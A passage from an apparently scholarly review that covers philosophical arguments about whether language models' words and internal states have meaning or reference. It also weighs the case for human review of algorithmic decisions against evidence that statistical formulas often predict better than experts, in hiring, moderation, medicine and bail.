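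Piantadosi and Hill make the argument more general. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text, as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill call text a low-dimensional projection of thought, something like a shadow. Such a projection can contain more information than it seems to. For example, a record of a pendulum's position leaves out its speed, but anyone can work out the speed from two successive positions. They cite a 1980 paper by Packard and colleagues, which showed that a record of one quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a much more complicated system. Nobody has shown that human thought meets the conditions for such a reconstruction, so this is only an analogy. Piantadosi and Hill claim that it shows, at minimum, that intuition is a poor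 guide to what a learner can recover from limited data.

Their other example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. In learning to predict shapes, it learned something that amounts to information about zinc.

By 2025 some supporters thought the matter settled, at least for language. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, writes that learning language through prediction "actually works", given a general-purpose network, a simple rule for reducing prediction error, the ability to follow associations over long distances, and a lot of text. Critics had objected that a chatbot could not draw a linguist's tree diagram of a sentence. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old, a highly competent speaker,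 cannot draw one either. He also argues that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can hardly all have mistaken parroting for competent use. This argument is weaker, since people credited even ELIZA with understanding. Neither argument answers Searle's objection, which already granted that a machine could use language perfectly.

In preliminary tests, Lupyan found that models trained only to predict text could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but had trouble writing sentences that were both grammatical and meaningless. They could do it after a little further training on instructions, and in an informal experiment GPT-5's nonsense was as meaningless as people's. One might expect a system that had learned only form to write grammatical nonsense easily. The results only hint that models learn grammar and meaning together through prediction, because the tests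 were small and the training text contains very little nonsense to imitate.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Even if a model keeps a record of where Jon's key is, supporters of this view still have to explain what makes the record *about* a key. Piantadosi and Hill answer with conceptual role semantics, the theory that meaning lies in the relations between a system's internal states. They first ask how much of an ordinary word's meaning consists of its link to a thing.

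A stock of known examples cannot be what gives the word "stamp" its meaning, because people would recognise postage stamps of kinds they had never thought of before. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, sell stamps larger than a house for very large packages, or replace physical stamps with an online record of payment. All of these share a role with ordinary stamps. Somebody pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter, and the post office then delivers the letter. When payment by credit card came in, everybody understood at once that stamps could be bought that way. The change in the meaning of "payment" had slightly changed the meaning of "stamp".

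Some terms, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to things that cannot exist, yet people can still think about them. The "morning star" and the "evening star" are both the planet Venus, but people once used the two names without knowing that, so their meanings must include more than the planet. Most people who use the physics equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration, could say little more about what a force is, but their thoughts about force are still meaningful.

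On this theory, people can find out whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by examining its training data. A model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters so that the post will deliver them has learned part of the role of the word "stamp", and so part of its meaning. Bender and Koller's octopus, which could not pick out a coconut, is then like a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O, because both know some but not all of what there is to know about a thing. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They also list what models lacked in 2022, including the ability to simulate how their own behaviour would change their surroundings.

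The main objection is that a pattern of relations can fit more than one set of things. The nine counts in the table could equally be counts for "violin", "viola" and "tractor" next to "play", "string" and "engine". *The Vector Grounding Problem* raises the question of what distinguishes this world's network of concepts from the indefinite number of others that would be equally coherent. If a correspondence between two structures were enough for meaning, almost anything could mean almost anything, because such correspondences are easy to find.

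Piantadosi and Hill hold that the right relations let a thinker work out what a word refers to, and some experiments support this. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes one by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3 saw a few colour names with their computer colour codes and then did well at giving the codes for other names. In a similar test, it learned words for directions on a grid of text characters, even when the experimenters rotated the whole grid. So the model already had much of the structure of colour and space, and a few examples were enough to attach that structure to the codes and the grid.

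Examples are needed to establish which way is north, because rotating north, south, east and west together leaves the relations between them unchanged. A larger network of relations leaves fewer natural alternatives, though it is always possible to construct an artificial one. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that structure can contribute to a word's meaning but is not enough without something outside it. They allow an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose whole meaning is their role in reasoning.

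### Reference inherited from other speakers

The history of a word may help support this view. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether the words in a model's output refer to things, leaving aside whether the model understands them. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but he has still said something about the mathematician Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone.

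Luke's advantage is that he picked up the name "Peano" from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. His word therefore refers to Peano even if, as Mandelkern and Linzen suppose, he has read only one sentence about the man, that sentence is false, and everything he believes about him fits Gödel better. This is *externalism* about reference, the view, due to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's example was elms and beeches. Plenty of people can't tell the two trees apart, but if such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must still mean beeches when that person says it.

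Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both used the word "water" in the same way and drew the same conclusions from it. Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because it had a different history on each planet. This is a difficulty for conceptual role semantics if the roles lie wholly inside the speaker, since the roles are the same but the references differ.

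Suppose that a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and produces the same false claim about Peano. According to the argument from form, the model's word "Peano" cannot refer, because strings of letters do not determine what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model's training strings have histories that connect them to Peano, even if the model has no more access to those histories than Luke did. Floridi and colleagues treat a model's use of borrowed meaning as a way around the grounding problem. For an externalist, most people come to refer to most things through this kind of borrowing.

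The argument works only if the model belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. One reason to doubt that it does is that speakers may have to intend to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of this requirement, in which the speaker must intend to pick out whoever fits certain beliefs, because Luke would then have referred to Gödel. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to follow common usage, which a small child can have without being able to explain what reference is. They say it is an open question whether a language model can meet this requirement, and people who think that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own will doubt it.

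In reply, they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. They add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen for sending and receiving text. He learns to use it well and one day sends "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that he had joined the community of speakers and that his words referred to things he had never seen. The case shows that isolation alone does not rule out reference. But Izzy is a person, with wishes and presumably intentions, which critics think a model lacks.

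Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Even that conclusion would be modest, because a speaker's words can refer in this way even if the speaker is wrong about nearly everything. But if models' words do refer, a chatbot's invented story about a real person is a false statement about that person, which is more serious than marks in the sand that form words by accident.

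### States that training keeps for a reason

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for meaning in a model's internal states instead of its words. They call their question the *vector grounding problem*, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because a network only turns numbers into other numbers. Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including a link between words and sensory images, agreement between two speakers on what they are talking about, and a connection to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these connect one representation to another, or take meaning for granted, and that the problem concerns *referential grounding*, the link between a representation and a thing in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on this point but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

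Their theory, which they take from mainstream work on how brains represent things, has two conditions. The first is that a state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. This is not enough, since smoke does not represent anything and cannot be mistaken. The second condition is a history of selection. Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because this was useful. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a neuron that fires when no edge is present is in error. On this theory, a state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training kept it for that reason.

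Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People's interactions with the world shaped what they wrote, and a model's states carry information about the world through that text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium have a similar origin, since few people have encountered it directly.

Training on prediction alone may not meet the second condition, because success then means only getting the next word right, which is a standard within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal instead to the further training on people's preferences. When people rank true answers above false ones, they introduce a standard that depends on how the world is. Training then keeps a state that carries information about uranium because it helps the model give true answers about uranium. If the model later gives a false answer, it has failed at something it was trained to do.

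*Coelho Mollo and Millière: The Vector Grounding Problem*, a Brains Blog post written after the final version of the paper came out in 2026, adds more tentatively that prediction can sometimes be enough in a restricted domain. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if some internal state tracks the position on the board.

The theory also implies that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. To show this, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything its wearer sees, hears and does, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, as Harnad recommended. But it would still have only recordings to learn from, and its task would still be to predict the next item in a sequence. In the later post, they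 point to newer systems that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Training links these systems' perception and action to success, so some of their states persist because they help produce a result in the world.

The condition about selection is the weak point because it concerns the past. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish showing that a mechanism contributes to a system's success now from showing that training kept it because of that contribution. The first claim is fairly easy to test by switching the mechanism off and seeing whether performance drops, but the second requires evidence about the training itself. When they audited an agent in a toy grid world and a set of pretrained word vectors, they found evidence for the first claim in both cases but could not certify the second in either. The experiments on board-game models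 that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite also provide evidence about the present, since they show that the states affect the output.

A supporter can reply that a gap in the evidence does not show that the history is missing, and that machines are easier to investigate than animals here. Developers can rerun the training of a small model under changed conditions, which nobody can do with the evolution of the eye. But people who rank answers often cannot check them, and then they reward the answer that looks true. Training may therefore have kept a state because it helps produce convincing answers, and under the theory that state would have a different function. The argument is stronger where success does not depend on opinion, for example when the test is whether a robot has picked up a cup.

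### Understanding of different kinds

In a 2022 survey, language researchers were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. They answered before ChatGPT was released, so the result is a poor guide to current opinion.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and proposed a middle position. They suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems, and that a machine's kind may differ from a person's. AlphaFold could illustrate this. It finds regularities across more protein structures than anyone could hold in mind, while a biochemist can briefly explain why a particular change to a protein would make a patient ill. Both could be said to have some grasp of proteins, though neither should do the other's job.

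The proposal makes the question easier to investigate, because researchers can study each kind separately. But unless someone specifies in advance what a given kind of understanding requires, any success can be counted as a new kind. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer call for such definitions but do not supply one. The paper offers a general framework in which the researcher chooses the questions a system has to deal with and the answers and explanations that will count. Under this framework, a model might understand a subject well enough for an exam but not well enough to treat a patient.

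Supporters of the view claim less than their critics sometimes suppose. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a system can have meaningful internal states without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. A reader of their post objected that a thermometer's reading corresponds to the temperature, yet the thermometer understands nothing about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that, since they require more than correspondence for meaning and make no claim about understanding. Freire and colleagues likewise hold that crediting a system with the ability to plan or communicate does not imply that it feels anything.

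They also do not claim that a model's meanings must match human ones. Piantadosi and Hill say explicitly that models do not capture human concepts perfectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's states represent features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept, even though people wrote the training text. A person checking such a model's output would find familiar words but might have no word for the feature that determined the answer.

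Meaning is also separate from reliability. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a state must be capable of being wrong to represent anything, but it can be wrong most of the time and still represent something. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed predator. Their alarm states still represent predators. Similarly, a chatbot could satisfy all three theories and still make factual errors, such as crediting Peano with Gödel's proof.

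## The case for human judgement as a corrective

Anyone with an encyclopaedia can correct a chatbot that credits Peano with Gödel's proof, and so could a second program that looks the fact up. The case for human judgement concerns decisions that nobody can look up, such as whether to send a patient home or delete a message. Its supporters argue roughly as follows:

1. The system's output depends on patterns in the data it receives.
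2. The right decision sometimes depends on what a case means to the people in it, or on what the decision will lead to, and the patterns do not capture this.
3. A person who looks at the case can grasp what the patterns miss.
4. So a person should be able to correct the system.

Researchers can test how a particular system works, how often its patterns leave out something important, and whether a person would notice. But what makes a decision right is partly a question of values, which no experiment can settle.

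The conclusion also needs two premises that people tend to leave unstated. The first is the empirical claim that *human reviewers*, the people who can accept or change a system's output, will prevent more harm than they cause. Their ability to understand the case does not establish this. The second is the value judgement that the improvement is worth the time and money it takes. "Able to correct" is also vague, since it could mean a right of appeal or a signature on every file.

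### Decisions that computers ought not to make

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, was disturbed to find that its users thought it intelligent. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", as Berry (2024) quotes him in *Judging Computation*. Weizenbaum thought the limits on computers were ethical, and that people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom because nobody had a way of making them wise.

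John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book and took it to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*, saying he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. But he argued that a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a person's, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs.

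McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and asked what the patient loses. He feared that people treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as objects.

This argument differs from the one above, because if correct results do not make a machine's decision acceptable, neither does a reviewer who corrects the wrong ones. Weizenbaum wanted people to keep such tasks for themselves. His claim about alien intelligence does support a human corrective, since it suggests that machines will make mistakes in matters people learn by growing up among other people. But he wrote before any machine had learned from a large share of what people have written about those matters. Such learning provides only second-hand experience, but that is more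 than he had reason to expect. In *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of the book, Angus (1979) reports Weizenbaum's view that everyday talk depends too much on context for a general solution to language understanding, which now looks too pessimistic if judged by performance alone.

It is also unclear how permanent he meant the limits to be. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, describes him as believing that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, but his own sentence about wisdom refers only to what people could build "now". A ban based on that sentence would need reconsidering whenever the machines improved, unlike one based on "always and necessarily".

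### Relevance

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of a book from 1972, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992) gave a more specific reason to expect machines to miss things. He asked how a program could tell which facts matter. To pick out two dots in a picture as eyes, it must already treat the picture as showing a face. To recognise the face, it must separate features such as hair from shadows and highlights, which it can do only if it has identified the setting as one where faces are likely, such as a home. It must then recognise the home by features that matter only in some wider setting, and so on without end. A programmer can stop the regress by listing the settings and what usually matters in each, but Dreyfus objected that the programmer could never finish the list, because in some situations "any fact may become important".

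Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because they are always in some situation, with bodies, needs and purposes that make certain facts stand out. Skill works in a similar way. A beginner at chess applies rules about controlling the centre and counting pieces, while a master looks at the board for a few seconds and sees that White must attack on the king's side. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the master still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously.

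Dreyfus's regress argument was directed at AI built from facts and rules. A modern neural network can find the eyes in a photograph although nobody has listed the settings in which faces occur, so the argument is no longer a good reason to think that machines can't pick out what is relevant. Dreyfus welcomed neural networks in 1992 because they learn from examples of situations and responses instead of rules, but he remarked that the designer can only hope the network will respond appropriately to new situations.

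His point about facts still applies to any system with a fixed set of inputs, such as the AI Clinician. But his account of expertise makes human reviewers harder to supervise. An expert who simply sees what to do may be unable to give reasons, so their judgement can look much like prejudice to others.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a professor at the University of Toronto, was concerned more with whether anything matters to a system than with what it can pick out. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith (2019) calls what AI does *reckoning*, which is calculation with representations by a system that has no commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. The University of Toronto summarises Smith's idea of *judgement* as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

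Suppose a pension office's register lists a man as dead, and he comes in to complain. A system that only reckons would treat his complaint as one more entry that conflicts with an earlier one. A clerk with judgement knows that the register is supposed to match the man, and that he can't pay the rent without his pension. Smith advises people to use AI for the reckoning it does well while strengthening their own commitment to judgement. He worries that people impressed by reckoning will stop expecting judgement from one another.

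But clerks sometimes believe the register over the person in front of them. Smith describes an ideal that people sometimes reach, and a reviewer who is capable of judgement may not use it late in an afternoon of reading files. The distinction also leaves open which tasks need judgement. Sentencing a criminal seems to, but a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is whichever produces the most good, could regard the choice of sentence as a very difficult calculation. And if a program followed a sensible procedure for complaints from people listed as dead, the man would get his pension whether or not the program cared about him.

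### The broken leg

The best-known example of a justified *override*, in which a reviewer replaces the system's output with another decision, comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who defended statistical formulas. In the 1950s he imagined an equation that uses a few facts about a professor to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person who then learned that the professor had just broken his leg would reject the prediction.

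The equation may still be a good one. Broken legs are so rare that its data provided no way to account for them. A person can override the equation without statistics on professors with broken legs, because everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to go out for the evening.

The danger is that someone with permission to override will start to see broken legs everywhere. The professor looks tired, or the film had poor reviews, or he mentioned a deadline. If a wrong prediction is equally bad in either direction, an override makes sense only when the new fact makes it more likely than not that he will stay at home. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

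odds of staying in, given the fact = odds of staying in before × P(fact | stays in) / P(fact | goes out).

If the equation's 90% is accurate, the odds of his staying in start at 1 to 9. A fact therefore justifies overriding the equation only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays in as on otherwise similar evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. But suppose he looks tired on half the evenings he stays in and a quarter of the evenings he goes out. The ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. A reviewer who overrode the equation whenever the man looked tired would be wrong on about 82% of those evenings. If the equation gave a 99% probability, the ratio would have to exceed 99. Better systems therefore leave fewer good reasons to override them, but reviewers are just as tempted to override them for weak reasons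 such as tiredness.

In Meehl's example, the reviewer had a fact that anyone who received it could have used. The equation could not use it when Meehl was writing, because nobody had made a variable for it. A current chatbot that received a message about the broken leg would presumably also predict an evening at home. The example is good evidence that whoever has the missing fact should be able to get it into the decision, but much weaker evidence that a machine could not use it.

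### Hiring, moderation, policing and medicine

Official guidance in Britain asks staff to check whether the correlations an AI system relies on make sense in the case they are considering, since most of the systems it covers rely on correlations and not on causes. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) summarises this guidance, which the Alan Turing Institute wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. It recommends that staff learn about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, and warns against relying on the output too little out of distrust.

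*Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) gives an example of what such a check could involve. A company wants good employees, and because replacing people who leave is expensive, it has an algorithm predict how long each applicant will stay. Length of stay is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what the company really wants to judge. The algorithm rejects Nora, a competent candidate, while Aron is hired with a very similar CV, except that he stayed longer in a job.

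The correlation makes sense in general, since people who have left one job quickly may well leave another. But if Nora left because her employer went bankrupt, a recruiter who reads this in her covering letter has good reason to disregard the short stay. This check is less reliable when a sound correlation seems strange or a false one seems plausible. The recruiter's judgement then depends on what they already believe about people, and those beliefs may be the source of the error.

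In content moderation, the same word can call for opposite decisions. One person sends a slur as an insult, and the target quotes it in a complaint. Members of the group it insults have *reclaimed* it and use it affectionately among themselves, and a newspaper reports that a politician said it. A filter that matches words treats all four messages alike, so it deletes the complaint along with the abuse.

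Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, describe the same difficulty with pictures. A platform may allow nudity in art but not elsewhere, and a photograph of baked goods may be an advertisement for drugs. They conclude that automated tools should seldom work without human review. They also cite press reports from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms sent moderators home and relied more on software. Removals rose sharply, yet the software caught far less of the questionable material. This suggests that the moderators had been helping, though the change was rushed and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

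The tools in that report either compared a file with known ones or classified it by its contents. A language model can also read the rest of the conversation, which is often enough to tell a quoted slur from an insult. Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the decision depends on who is speaking to whom, and the conversation may not reveal that to a model or a human moderator. Whether newspapers may print the word depends on the platform's policy, just as Sommer and Paxson's operator needed the site's policy to interpret an alarm.

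Police investigators have described what they want in similar terms. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators at a British agency about a planned system. They could not record the interviews, so the quotations come from the interviewers' notes. One investigator said, "Accuracy is understanding context like a human can", and called AI "a good start", after which a human should take over. Another had seen no automated tool as effective as "manual interpretation" and complained of false positives.

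The investigators also described an enormous volume of material, some of it distressing, and hoped a tool would leave them less to review. It could hardly do so if a person still had to examine everything. Nowack and colleagues conclude that full automation is very unlikely in this work. The interviews are good evidence of what investigators would accept, but weak evidence about whether investigators or a tool would decide better, because nobody compared their decisions.

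Clinical work offers a more precise example of missing context. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two hypothetical patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements match at one moment. A model that uses only data from that moment makes the same prediction for both, although one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A doctor who saw both patients the day before would know the difference, as would a model that followed patients over time, which is the kind the paper recommends.

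They also dislike tools that give doctors a finished conclusion to approve or reject, because this competes with the doctors' own reasoning and encourages automation bias. They prefer tools that help doctors with that reasoning. But they also write that most diagnostic errors arise from poor judgement under conditions such as time pressure, not from a lack of medical knowledge. Doctors commonly cling to a first impression or settle on a diagnosis before they have considered all the evidence, and experts seem especially prone to both. A doctor with a strong first impression may well read into the chart a reason to overrule a statistical prediction.

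### What the person contributes

Weizenbaum's objection to handing over the task and some legal reasons for a human decision apply however much a system knows. Where these reasons don't apply, what a reviewer can add depends on whether she is supplying missing facts, interpreting vague standards or weighing consequences.

The need for people to supply missing facts shrinks most as systems receive more context. Nora's covering letter, the conversation around the slur and the patients' earlier measurements can all go into the system. The need will not disappear, because somebody has to notice that a fact matters before recording it, and Dreyfus was right that no one can list all such facts in advance. But whoever notices such a fact could enter it and let the system revise its recommendation, even without the power to override the result.

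More context helps less with vague standards. Doctors diagnose sepsis in children using a score for failing organs and whether there is a "suspected or confirmed" infection. As Sokol and colleagues explain, people using the definition take "suspected" to mean that a doctor ordered a laboratory test for microbes, and doctors are known to order too many of these tests. A longer patient record would not settle what "suspected" ought to mean. A system can apply an agreed interpretation, and can learn from past decisions how people have usually interpreted a term. Where people have not agreed, someone with the authority to choose has to do so, and the choice may not last. One of the investigators pointed out that the government might lose interest in a particular activity, and the tool would then have to account for this.

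Weighing consequences involves both predicting what will happen and deciding how much it matters. Better data can improve the prediction, at least if the system has some grasp of causes. Suppose a model gives a probability p that a patient will need critical care if she goes home. Let L be the harm of sending home a patient who will need it, and K the harm of keeping one who won't. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, the hospital should keep her when

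p > K / (K + L).

The threshold is 5% if sending home the wrong patient is 19 times as bad as keeping one unnecessarily, and 20% if it is only four times as bad. The model supplies p, but K and L can't be derived from medical measurements, because they express how much people care about each outcome.

People therefore have to choose the values, though the hospital can choose them once, in advance, for all its patients. This is a strong reason for people to control the threshold, but a weaker reason for a person to review every discharge. Patients also differ in how much they mind another night in hospital, and a system can allow for that only if somebody asks them.

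## The case for judging systems by their accuracy

Once a hospital has decided how much worse it is to send home a patient who needs care than to keep one who doesn't, it can compare methods of choosing whom to keep by how bad their mistakes are overall. Some people think no other comparison matters. In their view, a doctor's understanding of her patient is valuable because it usually leads to better decisions, so if a formula leads to better decisions without any understanding, the hospital should use it.

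In this argument, accuracy has to reflect how serious each mistake is as well as the share of right answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will need critical care. A program that predicts "no" for everyone is right 95% of the time but misses all 50. Another program flags 200 patients, including 40 of the 50, so it raises 160 false alarms, misses 10 people and is right only 83% of the time. If missing a patient is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the second program is much better despite having fewer right answers, because its weighted errors total 160 + 10 × 19 = 350, compared with 50 × 19 = 950 for the first.

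### Predicting deaths without explaining them

Insurers have worked this way for centuries. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used records of births and deaths in Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland) to estimate how many people of each age lived there. He estimated that 445 people were aged 40 and 436 were aged 41, so a 40-year-old had about a 2% chance of dying within the year. His estimates for ages 70 and 71 were 142 and 131, a chance of about 8%.

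King William III was then selling life annuities, which pay the buyer a fixed sum every year until death. He charged fourteen times the yearly payment, which was too little for the young and too much for the old. Halley's table made it possible to set the price by age, although it did not list causes of death for the people of Breslau. Hardt and Recht conclude that "prediction requires no physics". Unknown outcomes often follow the patterns of past ones, and a forecaster can use a pattern without being able to explain it.

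An insurer only has to be right on average over many customers, but a doctor or a parole board decides about one person at a time, and it seems natural that understanding that person would help.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared two ways of making predictions from the same facts about a person, such as test results and life history. Under the *clinical* method, a human judge considers the facts, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference, and makes a prediction. Under the *mechanical* method, an equation or some other fixed procedure makes it. William Grove and Paul Meehl reviewed 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found that the mechanical method was almost always as good as the clinical one or better, across a wide range of predictions.

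The typical margin is modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies on human health and behaviour, found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average. The mechanical method was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts seldom did better, so the results must have been close in many of the other studies. Even when the results are close, the mechanical method is preferable if it costs less to run than a case conference.

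Reviews of this research suggest that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it, so experts may still be useful when a formula makes the prediction. In these studies, the experts and the formulas worked from the same facts, which could include human judgements turned into numbers, such as an interviewer's ratings. The reviews also suggest that the type of formula matters less than whether a formula or a person combines the information.

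### How an expert can know more and predict worse

A formula uses only the facts in the record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, represents these facts as X, the formula's prediction as f(X), and a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts missing from the record, such as signs of remorse. ε stands for *noise*, which includes the judge's tiredness and details of the defendant's manner that predict little or nothing.

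A little algebra shows how these can balance out. Suppose the formula makes the best possible use of X, and that the judge's extra knowledge, faulty weighting and noise are unrelated to each other. Then, measuring error as the average squared distance between prediction and outcome,

judge's error = formula's error − G + W + N,

where G is what the judge gains from knowing U, W is what she loses by giving the recorded facts the wrong weights, and N is what she loses to noise. Imagine a formula that predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, with an error of 9. A doctor's extra knowledge takes off 2, but faulty weighting adds 1 and noise adds 2, so her error is 10. She understands more about her patients than the formula captures, and she predicts worse.

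There is evidence that courts weigh factors poorly. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a two-factor rule best explained the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participants. American federal courts say they consider up to thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers might confuse two trademarks, but only two appear to affect the result. Two well-chosen factors can work surprisingly well, but if judges say they weigh thirteen and use two, much of the understanding they report does not affect their decisions.

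Noise in human judgment is hard to separate from honest disagreement. Asylum judges differ enormously in how often they grant asylum, even when cases are assigned at random, but some may believe in being more generous. A better sign of noise is that judges are somewhat more likely to decide the other way after a run of similar decisions, as if a refusal were due after several approvals. The earlier cases have no bearing on the next one. A formula avoids this inconsistency because it always gives the same answer to the same facts, though that answer may be wrong.

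### Bail

Judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested whether a program could do this better. They chose bail partly because the law required the judges in their data to consider only what the defendant might do if released. Their program used a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, to predict the risk of what they call crime, which they measured mainly as failure to appear in court.

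The records show what released defendants did, but nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done. They might not have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal history, because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason outside the record, such as a gang tattoo. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because chance determined which judge heard a case, and some judges were more lenient than others.

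Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because chance determines which judge a defendant gets, the two groups of 100 should be similar. The researchers have records of how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so they can let the program choose which 10 of them to jail, based on its risk ratings. They then count how many of the remaining 80 missed court and compare this with the strict judge's 80. The method fails for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

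In simulations, following the program cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The program could achieve gains of this kind while also reducing racial disparities. These are estimates of what would have happened if courts had followed the program, not of the effect of giving judges its advice.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. This makes sense if day-to-day variation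 caused many of their errors, because the model would copy only their usual habits.

### Later results and unfair contests

More recent research supports the program less strongly. Ashesh Rambachan (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, reanalyzed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges made such mistakes was better than leaving every case to the judges, but letting it decide every case was better only under some views about how to weigh preventing crime against jailing people.

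In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges acting alone with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool used by courts that adds up points for nine factors. The decision was whether to release a defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash payment. The study measured how often the judges and the tool were wrong about whether a defendant would offend again. The tool made more mistakes, especially false alarms, so following it would have meant requiring cash unnecessarily.

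The PSA result is a useful check on the claim that formulas beat experts, since the PSA is the kind of simple formula that is supposed to win. But the Kleinberg program is a very different tool, so we can infer little about one from a result for the other. A common measure of such tools is the probability that they give a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found scores from 0.64 to 0.73, which leaves plenty of room for a good judge to do better.

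None of these tools is a language model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that machine learning helps most with rich material such as text, sound and video, whereas bail tools work from a short list of facts. A language model could also read the police report and the victim's statement. That might give it some of the information that only the judge has now, or expose it to the same vivid details that mislead judges.

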